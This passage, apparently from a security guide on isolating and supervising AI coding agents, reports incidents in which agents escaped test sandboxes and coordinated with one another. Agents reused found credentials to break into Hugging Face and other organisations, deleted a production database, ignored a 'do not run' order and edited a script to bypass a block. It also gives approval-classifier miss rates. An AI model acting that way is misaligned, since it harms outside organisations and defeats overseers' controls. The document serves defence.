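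On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator access to the service. It took the service offline, rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new jobs and blocked the flaw it knew about. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet again through a different flaw. They found credentials that Hugging Face's users had exposed publicly and used them to break into Hugging Face. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of its production workers, which are processes that handle datasets, and had downloaded four private code repositories.

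So removing the shared credential was sensible but not enough, because the path out through the package service was still there.

OpenAI had also meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the package service, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents needed only permission to install packages. Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked for six days at OpenAI's offices. They relied heavily on AI agents to read some 1,300 very long transcripts, so the counts are approximate. They didn't check OpenAI's own report and concentrated on the week from 7 July, so the history of the earlier weeks comes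 mostly from OpenAI.

The package service's traffic would have shown that the isolation had failed. Such a service should contact package registries and little else, but the first outside page that agents reached on 8 July was an open-source project's bug tracker. An alert for any address that isn't a registry would have caught that request. The messages were also visible, averaging about nine a minute over the roughly five days that METR counted, and they came from jobs that had no reason to send any.

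A repair agent is much less likely to behave like this. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and surrounding software it ships with its coding agent Codex cut the tendency to attack out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of the earlier level. But the earliest attempt OpenAI describes, on 8 May, happened in a training run where an agent had to complete a spreadsheet, not in a hacking test. The agent couldn't reach the Google Drive files that the spreadsheet referred to, so it tried to get to the internet through the package service, and failed. A build that depends on a missing file could put a repair agent in the same position, and many companies' pipelines also fetch packages through a shared internal service.

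OpenAI now bars high-risk jobs from reaching the internet directly or through another service. It also puts two independent layers of network control around them and prevents jobs from changing their own network rules.

### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a simpler failure. An outside company, Irregular, had built hacking exercises in which Claude had to find hidden text on a simulated network. Anthropic told Claude in the instructions that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, and nobody had checked.

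Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, in which Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. In the worst incident, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's production data. In another, it published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran.

Anthropic's later assessment added a fourth incident, from January 2026, found in transcripts that the first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. It also withdrew its strong claims about what the models had believed. In July it had written that Claude believed the real systems were part of the exercise, but it now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it. Anthropic still believes that none of the four incidents would have happened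 if the environments had been isolated as intended.

This traffic would have been even easier to spot than OpenAI's, because any successful connection to a public address contradicted the design, and in one incident Claude scanned roughly 9,000 targets. Anthropic accepts that checking every access path beforehand and reading the network logs more thoroughly would have helped reveal the problem sooner. In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complains that the earliest incident known at that point, from April, went undetected for about three months. The January incident went undetected for about seven months.

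Trying to load a public web page would have revealed Anthropic's open connection but not OpenAI's flawed package service. The attempt would have failed from OpenAI's containers, and a tester might have taken that as proof of isolation. A team therefore has to test each service the agent can reach as well as the agent's own connection. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation, and to have the model try to escape first, under close supervision and with no internet access. It also wants limits worded as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as descriptions that may turn out to be false.

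### NIST's work on agent identity

In January 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked industry how to secure AI agents. Its questions covered risks particular to agents, good development practice, how to assess an agent's security, how to constrain and monitor the environments where agents run, and research priorities. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the center also planned listening sessions with the finance, health care and education sectors. AWS replied that every agent needs its own identity and that the main controls should be outside the agent, where nobody can switch them off by manipulating the model. AWS sells such controls, and the Hugging Face incident only partly supports its point about placing them outside the agent, because the agents got past OpenAI's package service even though it was outside them.

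The guidance on identity came from a separate NIST project. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher, et al., 2026) requested comments on a plan to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The more than 600 responses shaped the ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published in October.

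Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises the principles. Under them, each agent has its own identity, which the team can trace to whoever launched it. Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable. Its permissions are separate from what it decides to try, and its actions go into a record it can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and products don't satisfy all ten principles, and it hasn't yet published its practice guide. For now, a team can check its design against the principles but has no configuration to copy.

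In September, NIST (2026) also completed guidelines on protecting access tokens. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) reports that they cover how long tokens last, how to revoke them, what to log and how to prevent the reuse of stolen ones. The guidelines deal mainly with digitally signed tokens rather than the plain API keys that agents often find in files.

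In October NIST and two US security agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and evaluation. One is to confirm containment before agents resume work, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. OpenAI's tests had resumed two days after responders found the compromise in July, and agents escaped again a day later. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the guidance leaves victims exposed. The objection has some force, because the practices are for companies that develop AI models, and the organisations their agents break into have to detect the intrusions themselves. Hugging Face detected its intrusion, but the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had not noticed theirs.

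### The cost of upkeep

Isolation takes a lot of work to maintain. From April, for example, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features. Most teams had met their targets by early summer. But the whole company was hardening systems that hold its models and its customers' data, so the figure is a poor guide to how much work one team would need to do on a repair agent.

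Isolation also makes tasks harder, and an agent that can't finish its task may become more dangerous. In OpenAI's hacking test, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Some were probably impossible. A team that blocks a repair agent's internet access should therefore supply the packages the build needs and tell the agent to stop and report when something is missing.

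Isolation takes continuing work, largely because networks change. OpenAI warns that several unrelated changes over days or weeks can combine to open a gap. A pipeline can check for some gaps automatically. At the start of each job, a short script tries to reach a public website, first directly and then through the package service, and tries to log in to production. If any attempt succeeds, the job stops. This check adds seconds to a job and would have caught Anthropic's open connection. It would probably have missed the flaws in OpenAI's package service, which nobody knew about. Finding flaws like those takes testers who try to break out, and a small company can't run such tests often.

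The measures also differ a lot in how much work they take. Restricting the permissions of GitHub's job token takes a few lines of configuration. Maintaining a list of permitted addresses is far more work, because a new dependency can break the build until someone updates the list. A small team could reasonably keep such a list only for agents that read outsiders' text or can reach a valuable credential. The objection justifies being selective in this way, but it is a weak reason for letting an agent use a developer's token.

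### Unused credentials

The fourth assumption of older automation was that an unused credential is harmless. This was roughly true for scripts, because a script uses only the credentials its author named. A forgotten token on the same machine went unused unless an intruder found it.

An agent can search for credentials. On 10 July, one of OpenAI's agents found 14 Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset, confirmed that they still had write access, and shared them with the other agents. On 19 July, agents running a different model found a signing key that earlier agents had left in the package service's storage, and used it to regain administrator access. No company had issued these credentials to the agents that used them.

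These agents were working on hacking tests, and OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the July attack to be unusually persistent. Agents on ordinary coding tasks seldom search for credentials, and most forgotten tokens are probably never found. But an unused token doesn't benefit its owner, so there is little reason to accept even a small risk by keeping it.

A team should count every working credential an agent can reach as part of that agent's access, and delete the ones that no job needs. If nobody knows whether any job needs a credential, the team can usually find out by disabling it for a week.

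## Policy-as-code for agent actions

A narrow credential limits what an agent can reach, but an owner often wants finer limits than a credential can express. The company with the wrong invoice dates might want its repair agent to deploy to staging only after the tests have passed, and an ordinary access token can't include that condition. The company can write the condition in policy-as-code, which is security rules written as versioned, testable code that a program evaluates to allow or refuse a change or action.

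### From checking files to checking actions

Teams first used policy-as-code mainly to check infrastructure files before deployment. For example, a developer might write a Terraform file that creates an Amazon storage bucket and sets its access to "public-read", which lets anyone on the internet download the contents. Terraform produces a plan listing the changes it would make, and the pipeline passes this plan to Open Policy Agent, an open-source program that evaluates rules. Scalr's *Policy Enforcement Cheat Sheet* includes a short rule that compares each bucket's access setting with a list of public settings and reports any match. According to HashiCorp's *Define Open Policy Agent policies for HCP Terraform*, the hosted version of Terraform treats an empty list of results as a pass.

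Policy-as-code works because it can check a plan before any change is made. But an agent with a shell can change infrastructure without writing a file. The PocketOS agent deleted a database with one request to the hosting company, so there was no plan to check. For agents, the check has to happen when the agent requests an action, before the action runs.

A language model only produces text, and a surrounding program turns that text into tool calls. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* recommends checking each call at that point, outside both the model and the tools. A model that an outsider has misled can't be trusted to enforce its own limits, and checks scattered across many tools are hard to audit. AWS sells a gateway that does this, which became generally available on 3 March, according to *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now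 generally available* (2026).

### How a policy engine decides

AWS's gateway uses Cedar, an open-source policy language that AWS developed. Each request to Cedar has four parts: the principal (who is asking), the action, the resource it would affect, and the context (the circumstances). According to AWS's *Policy Overview*, the gateway takes the principal from a login token and the action from the name of the tool. The resource is the gateway, and the context contains the arguments of the tool call, such as the amount of a refund.

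The model can't change the identity in the token, but it chooses the arguments, and text from an outsider may have influenced that choice. *AgentCap* (2026) therefore adds the origin of each argument to the decision. Its policies can permit a payment that the user requested and refuse one whose recipient came from a document the agent read.

Cedar then combines the rules in a fixed way:

1. If any "forbid" rule matches the request, Cedar refuses it.
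2. Otherwise, if any "permit" rule matches, Cedar allows it.
3. If no rule matches, Cedar refuses it.

Cedar denies requests by default, so a policy's author can list the few actions an agent needs without having to foresee every dangerous one. A "forbid" rule always takes precedence over a "permit" rule, so a security team can set a limit that no other team's permission overrides. AWS has proved mathematically that the order of the rules doesn't affect the decision.

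### A policy for the repair agent

The policy below is for the agent that repairs the billing service. Lines that begin with two slashes are comments.

```
// Rule 1. The repair agent may deploy and restart the staging
// copy of the billing service once the tests have passed.
permit (
  principal == Agent::"billing-repair",
  action in [Action::"deploy", Action::"restart"],
  resource == Service::"billing-staging"
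)
when { context.testsPassed };

// Rule 2. No agent may delete storage anywhere.
forbid (
  principal is Agent,
  action == Action::"deleteVolume",
  resource
);
```

Suppose the agent makes three requests after its tests have passed:

| Request | Rule 1 (permit) | Rule 2 (forbid) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy to the staging service | Matches | Doesn't match | Allow |
| Read the production database | Doesn't match | Doesn't match | Refuse, because nothing permits it |
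| Delete a staging storage volume | Doesn't match | Matches | Refuse, because rule 2 forbids it |

Cedar would refuse the deletion even without rule 2, because nothing permits it. Rule 2 matters if a colleague later gets tired of refusals and adds a rule that lets the agent do anything in staging. By its own account, the PocketOS agent thought it was deleting a staging volume, so such a rule would have covered what it was trying to do.

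Cedar skips any rule that causes an error when evaluated. If the record of test results is missing, Cedar skips rule 1 and refuses the deployment, which is safe. But suppose rule 2 applied only to volumes marked as holding customer data, and somebody forgot to set that mark on a new volume. Cedar would skip the prohibition, and the colleague's broad permission would allow the deletion. Cedar's designers chose this behaviour because one faulty rule could otherwise make a working application refuse every request. That is sensible for an online shop but risky for an agent that can delete things. Cedar reports the errors with its decision, so the calling program can refuse any request for which a "forbid" rule caused an error.

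### The same deletion with a found token

These rules apply only to requests that reach the policy engine. AWS describes its gateway as a checkpoint that the model can't get around, but acknowledges that an agent can call a service directly from a shell instead. The PocketOS agent did this with a token it found. A rule in the agent's own coding tool that covered only its built-in deletion tools would not have applied to that call.

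The service that carries out the action therefore has to enforce the rule too. Copying the policy above to Railway would not have been enough, because rule 2 covers only agents and Railway would probably have treated the request as coming from Crane, who had created the token. Refusal by default would have stopped the deletion if Railway had allowed that token only to manage web domains. AWS similarly says that if an agent's role has no permission to delete, the agent can't delete anything in AWS's cloud, either through its managed tools or from a shell.

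Some people need to delete volumes, however, and an agent might find one of their tokens. A rule that applies to every caller protects against this because it doesn't depend on recognising an agent. For example, Railway (2026) now delays all volume deletions by 48 hours, and Abdelwahab adds that it also delays deleting the backups. The delay helps only if the owner notices in time, and the service may still be down until then.

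Crane wants services to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name or answering a text message or email. Typing the name is a weak check because an agent can do it as easily as a person can. A message to the owner's phone is much better, provided the agent can't read the owner's messages.

### Written instructions and enforced rules

An instruction file can state the same rule as a policy, such as "never delete storage", but the instruction works only if the model follows it. PocketOS had safety rules in its project configuration, and Crane concluded afterwards that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing." He also cites a December 2025 case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the order and then ran more commands.

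*Before the Tool Call* (2026) reports that PCAS, a system that enforces policies outside the model, raised policy compliance from 48% to 93% across several leading models. These figures are second-hand, but the paper presents a competing system, so there is little incentive to overstate PCAS's results.

Instructions are still worth writing. AWS recommends giving coding agents a short file of security requirements so that later checks have fewer problems to catch. Instructions can also express preferences that are hard to turn into a rule, such as "make the smallest change that fixes the date". A team can test whether a limit is enforced by asking what would happen if the model ignored it. If the model could still delete the storage, for example, the limit is only an instruction.

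AWS also offers a tool that uses a model to translate plain English into Cedar rules, which a second program then checks mathematically. The checker finds rules that can never apply, such as one that requires a customer to be on both the gold and the platinum tier, and rules that allow everything. But it can't check whether a rule matches what the author meant. If the model translated "staging" as "staging and production", the rule could pass the check and still be wrong, so someone who knows what the author intended should read the rule.

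### Keeping the policy out of the agent's reach

If the policy is in the billing repository and the gateway loads it from the agent's working branch, the agent can give itself a new permission as easily as it edits a test. GPT-6 Astra did something similar in OpenAI's simulation when it added an exception to a deployment script that had blocked it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor called FORGE, but its formal guarantees don't cover a policy that lets an agent modify the policy itself. A team should therefore keep the policy in a separate repository that the agent can't write to, and have the gateway load only the approved version.

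The facts the policy relies on need the same protection. Rule 1 requires passing tests, so it should rely only on tests the agent can't change. Otherwise, the agent can satisfy the rule by deleting a failing test instead of fixing the problem. Similarly, an agent that can change which machines count as "staging" could make the rule cover production.

People can also loosen a policy by mistake. AWS gives the example of a shop's rule that allows bulk discounts except on limited-edition products. Somebody adds a condition that limits the exception to orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets a discount that the old rule didn't allow, even though the extra condition makes the rule look stricter. Cedar's analysis tool compares the two versions and reports that the new one is more permissive. A pipeline could run this comparison on every policy change and require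 a second approval whenever the policy becomes looser.

### Trial runs and temporary exceptions

A strict new rule can stop legitimate work, and a team locked out of its own deployments may be tempted to switch off the whole policy. Testing the rule first on a month of recorded requests is safer, if the log holds enough detail to show which ones the rule would have refused.

AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes a similar trial on live requests. The engine evaluates the new rule but only logs the result, and it counts how often the rule would have changed the decision. If the count stays at zero for days or weeks, enforcing the rule shouldn't block current work. If the count rises, somebody should read the requests that raised it, because they may be ordinary work or what the rule is meant to stop.

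A count of zero doesn't show that the rule would stop a dangerous request, since there may not have been one during the trial. The team should therefore keep a set of invented requests, like the three in the table, and run them whenever the policy changes. A trial also can't show how an agent would react to a refusal. AWS's product has a separate log-only setting for the whole engine, which turns off enforcement of every rule but still logs decisions. If someone forgot to change it back, the log could list refusals for requests that the engine hadn't blocked.

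Exceptions need an end date, because people forget to remove them. Cedar can compare the current time with a fixed limit, so a temporary permission could look like this:

```
// Production logs for the due-date fault.
// Ends at 17:00 UTC on 15 January 2027.
permit (
  principal == Agent::"billing-repair",
  action == Action::"readLogs",
  resource == Service::"billing-production"
)
when { context.time.now < 1800032400 };
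```

The number is the deadline in seconds since the start of 1970. After that, the rule no longer matches and Cedar refuses the request again, even if everyone has forgotten the exception. AWS's documentation is inconsistent about whether its gateway supports date comparisons. *Policy Overview* lists them as unsupported, but the post on why AWS chose Cedar shows a rule that uses one. A team should set an exception to end in five minutes and check that it does.

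### Refusals as warning signs

AWS's gateway logs every decision, so a team can count refusals for each agent. A few are normal, especially in the first weeks, because the author of a policy that refuses by default will have forgotten to grant some permissions. How the agent responds to a refusal is more informative than the count. An agent that reports the refusal and stops is working as intended. If it tries the same action through another tool or with another credential, it is trying to get around the refusal, and somebody should review the session.

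When Cedar denies a request, its response also lists any "forbid" rule that matched. If the request only lacked permission, the response lists no rule. A missing permission is often an oversight in the policy, but a request that matches rule 2 deserves attention the first time, because nothing in the repair agent's job requires deleting storage.

An agent may also ask for a change to the policy, in a message to its user or in a pull request. The innocent explanation is that the policy is too narrow, which is more likely if several agents ask for the same permission while doing similar work. A reviewer can check whether the original task needs the permission. An agent fixing a due date might reasonably ask to read a staging log, but it has no obvious need to delete a volume or turn off a rule.

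AWS's gateway removes some of this evidence. When an agent requests the list of available tools, the gateway leaves out any that the policy would always refuse. This prevents some bad requests, but the team never learns that the agent would have made them. Prevention probably matters more than the evidence, and an agent with a shell may still produce evidence by trying the action there.

### Sequences and intentions

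Cedar evaluates each request separately. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) notes that this limits rules that depend on the order of an agent's actions. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent uploads a harmless status report, overwrites the report with a confidential inventory, and then leaks the inventory by running the same upload command again.

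The Tether system runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds back its network requests. It records which files the command reads and writes, marks any file that may now contain confidential data, and applies the changes only if the policy allows them. In tests on two sets of recorded coding sessions, Tether stopped every attack it could trace. This result excludes attacks through databases and background programs, which Tether can't trace in detail but can block altogether. Tether wrongly stopped 2.3% of the harmless sessions in one set and 5.0% in the other. At the higher rate, a company with 1,000 harmless tasks a day would have about 50 interruptions.

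FORGE instead records which messages and files may have influenced each action. One of its rules blocks a message from leaving the company if the message depends on both an outsider's text and a secret. The Rule of Two would entirely remove the agent's access to outsiders' text, its access to secrets, or its ability to send messages outside the company, whereas FORGE blocks only the messages that combine all three. On AgentDojo, FORGE was about as secure as an established method of tracking data and let agents complete substantially more of their tasks. This is only modest evidence for pipelines, because AgentDojo was one of the simulators that missed most of the successful attacks in GitInject's live tests.

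No such rule can determine whether a permitted action is a good idea. For example, Rule 1 lets the repair agent deploy a version of the billing service that prints a different wrong date. Tether's results also exclude attacks that break no rule about data or access and are harmful only because of what they mean, such as a subtle change to a calculation. Sistla and colleagues argue that no formal rule can stop these attacks without also blocking useful work.

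AWS divides controls into deterministic controls, model-based controls and human review. Deterministic controls, such as policies and vulnerability scanners, give the same result every time and suit anything a team can state as a rule. Model-based controls, such as an AI reviewer that compares a change with its written scope, can take intent into account but may miss things or give inconsistent answers. AWS reserves human review for risk decisions that the other two cannot make. In the invoice example, a policy would keep the agent out of production, a reviewing model might flag an unrequested change to the tax calculation, and a person would decide whether to release the fix before the month-end invoices go out.

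AWS warns that an agent's code can pass every deterministic check and still be wrong. Deterministic checks guarantee only consistent results, so a badly written rule will give the same wrong answer every time.

### Does a passed check mean a compliant change?

This fifth assumption was never quite true, even for infrastructure files. The rule against public storage at the start of this section checks only one access setting on each bucket. Amazon also lets an owner make a bucket public through a separate access policy, and a file that does this passes with an empty list of problems.

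An agent is more likely than a developer to find that gap because it can try many versions in a few minutes. Suppose a user asks an agent to let a business partner download some files. The agent sets the bucket to public, and the check rejects the change. The agent reads the error message, tries the separate access policy instead, and passes. It may have been looking only for a version that worked, with no intent to evade the check. A pass after several rejections is weaker evidence than a pass on the first attempt, so the log should show reviewers how many attempts there were.

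It is safer to assume that a pass means only that the policy check found no violations in what it examined. Where the result of an action matters, the team should test that too. For storage, that means trying to download one of the files after deployment, without logging in, from a computer outside the company.

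## Approving actions: people and classifiers compared

A policy can block every deletion of storage, but nobody can write a rule for every command an agent might need. When no rule applies, the agent waits while a person or a program decides whether to approve each proposed action before it runs. The approver may have no way to undo a mistake.

Coding tools have mostly left approval to the user. The agent shows a command and waits for a click. It may ask hundreds of times in a session, and nearly all the requests are harmless, so people stop reading them closely and approve out of habit. This approval fatigue is older than agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research from 2010 in which people gave little thought to accepting consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate.

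Even an attentive user may learn little from an approval prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. Weak user review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent run everything without asking, and in 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a single raw command line.

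### The case for each arrangement

A team can have a person approve every risky action, have a classifier do so, or reserve human approval for the few actions that nobody can undo.

A person may know things that aren't recorded in any file, such as that the finance team is using the staging database this week. Only the user knows what a vague request meant. Anthropic concedes that switching to its classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who approves every action carefully.

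A classifier checks the hundredth command as closely as the first, and it can run overnight. Without one, the realistic alternative is often no check at all. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), a post by OpenAI staff about the company's own classifier, reports that some frustrated users switch to a mode without restrictions, and that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command that begins with "python".

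Asking a person to approve only irreversible actions saves their attention for the decisions that matter most. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and finds that sending them every action can be less safe than sending fewer. This result comes from a calculation rather than an experiment with people, but some engineers already work this way. In *Running auto mode in production*, a post for Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves most approvals to the classifier but verifies each call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure.

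Products don't always make this middle course easy. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed five commercial agents and found that the only alternative to constant prompts was often an automatic reviewer that users could barely control.

### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented action classifier. Anthropic launched it as an option on 24 March 2026 and made it the default on most individual and team plans in August. Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation now describes it as the starting mode for all interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code.

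Suppose an agent is correcting the invoice date in auto mode:

1. It searches the billing code for the faulty function. Auto mode doesn't check actions that only read.
2. It edits the function. Auto mode doesn't check edits inside the project folder either, because the team can review them later as part of the change.
3. It runs the tests from the shell. Shell commands, web requests, outside tools and file operations elsewhere on the machine all go to the classifier, unless a narrow rule already allows them. A fast filter reads the command and gives a one-word answer, block or allow. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt, but it allows the tests.
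4. It tries to overwrite the history of the main branch. The filter flags the command, so the classifier reads the same material again and this time reasons step by step. It compares the action with more than twenty rules on what to block, then with a short list of exceptions, then with what the user asked for.
5. The classifier blocks the command. The agent receives the reason, along with an instruction to find a safer approach and not to look for a way round the block.

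After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent has to stop and ask the user. In a pipeline there is usually nobody to ask, so the program ends.

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, because an agent could otherwise cause a bad decision by claiming that the user had "implicitly approved" something. It also removes the results of tool calls, which could contain an outsider's text. A separate program scans those results for prompt injection and adds a warning for the agent.

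Anthropic also tried a classifier that was given the full record. It did worse on overreaching actions, perhaps because a longer record is harder to read. A classifier given only the tool calls let the fewest dangerous actions through, but it blocked actions that users had clearly requested. Under the chosen design, if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the name in a list or invented it.

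### The March results

Anthropic published results for the fast filter alone and for the whole classifier. A false positive is a harmless action that the classifier blocks, and a false negative is a dangerous one that it allows.

| | False positives, 10,000 real calls | False negatives, 52 real overreaching actions | False negatives, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
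| Filter and reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step makes auto mode usable by cutting the number of harmless calls it blocks from about 850 to about 40 in every 10,000. But it also more than doubles the share of overreaching actions that get through.

The 17% figure is uncertain because it rests on 52 actions, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The sample also omits overreach that nobody noticed, because it includes only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged afterwards.

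The classifier does better on data leaks, probably because sending passwords to an unknown address is wrong under almost any request. Whether a deletion is wrong depends on what the user authorised, and most of the misses that Anthropic examined were mistakes about authorisation. The classifier identified the danger, but treated something the user had said as consent when it didn't cover the action. For example, it took "Clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a branch's history. In other cases, it took the user's earlier approval of a similar action as consent. Anthropic has tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

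A developer can therefore reduce these misses by naming the target and the limit in the request. "Delete my local branches that are already merged" leaves much less to interpret than "clean up old branches".

OpenAI's classifier, Auto-review, missed 9.7% of overreaching actions in OpenAI's own tests, but the company generated those cases artificially, so the figure doesn't show that Auto-review is better than Anthropic's classifier. Auto-review also works differently from Anthropic's product, in that OpenAI lets the agent act freely inside a sandbox and reviews only actions that would leave it. In a typical sample of 10,000 actions, 720 went to the classifier, which refused seven. The agent found another way in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

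OpenAI measures how rarely Auto-review gets in the way by the share of user-approved requests that it also approves, which is 99.1%. But some of those users presumably approved requests out of habit, so agreement with them doesn't prove that the requests were harmless.

### The test with 1,053 people

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) compared the classifier directly with people. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier.

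The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers blocked six that the classifier had allowed. The remaining cells follow by subtraction.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
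| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or the classifier could have stopped a command, 943 would have been blocked, only six more than the classifier blocked alone. Testers caught about 5% of the commands that the classifier missed and about 15% of those that it blocked, so the commands that were hard for the classifier seem to have been hard for testers as well.

When a team uses both a classifier and human approval, the classifier's blocks are safer if overriding them takes deliberate effort. If each block merely brought up the usual approval prompt, and users behaved like these testers, they would approve 800 of the 937 blocked commands, though people would probably look harder if they knew that a classifier had blocked a command. Anthropic now requires deliberate effort for data leaks, so a user who wants to send secrets to an outside address has to leave auto mode or run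 the command personally.

Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate didn't change. The testers' decline looks like fatigue, although those who reached 50 prompts may have been approving commands quickly from the start. Even early in a session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue can't be the only reason they let them through. Some may not have understood the command, and others may have assumed that nothing in a test could do harm.

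Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the people or the classifier blocked in this test, and an approver who refused everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% false-positive rate from March suggests that the classifier didn't get its score by refusing indiscriminately, but that rate comes from an earlier version of the classifier and different commands.

### What users do with prompts

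Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. This alone doesn't show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would do the same if 97% of the prompts were for harmless commands. Anthropic compares this figure with the 39% of Claude's plans that users reject. People often reject a plan because they want a different solution, not because it is dangerous, so the gap in rejection rates exaggerates the difference in care. The gap still suggests that users read plans, which tell them in ordinary language what will happen.

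Many users have stopped seeing prompts for the most powerful commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete files or send data. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

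People often create a rule of this kind to get on with their work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or delivery pressure, and that a tool shouldn't treat them as evidence that the user wants the same decision in future. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules because they would let commands skip the classifier. Those rules apply again as soon as the user leaves auto mode, so a team should delete them.

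Anthropic also looked at harm in real use. It had a model review sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, grading how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant roughly deleting rows from a production database, or worse. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

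### How far to trust these figures

Anthropic ran or commissioned all of these tests, and it sells a product that people use more when they don't have to watch it. But it has also published unflattering results, including the 17%, so there is no particular reason to suspect the raw counts, though there is doubt about what they measure.

The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so developers whose own database was at risk would surely be more careful. Even if those developers caught three times as many clearly dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch only about 41%, less than half the classifier's share. The classifier therefore probably does catch more of these commands than developers would, though the size of the gap in everyday work is unknown.

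People did much better in an independent study under different conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages. Participants who were asked to approve or reject every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, the sessions were short, and overreach was common. Any of these could explain why her participants blocked so much more than Anthropic's testers.

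In another group, a model let through eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached. These participants blocked 53.9% of the overreach, so fewer prompts didn't make them stricter. A third group wrote its own rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about, and blocked only about 40% of all overreach. If a team knows that an agent should never do something, a rule that forbids it is safer than a prompt.

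The figures from flagged sessions are the weakest evidence because the sessions aren't a random sample. If Anthropic's systems flag auto mode sessions more readily over trivial matters, a smaller share of those flagged sessions would involve serious harm, even if auto mode prevented none. Users also choose their mode, and someone who follows the Gusto engineer's practice approves actions by hand exactly when working on production, where serious damage is possible. Manual sessions could therefore contain more serious harm even if manual approval were the better safeguard.

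### Independent tests of the classifier

The most critical results come from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested auto mode in April on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. An agent had to cancel jobs, delete branches or stored files, or restart services, and near-identical items belonging to other people were next to the right ones. The agent attempted 253 changes, of which 142 affected something the user hadn't authorised. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142 (81.0%).

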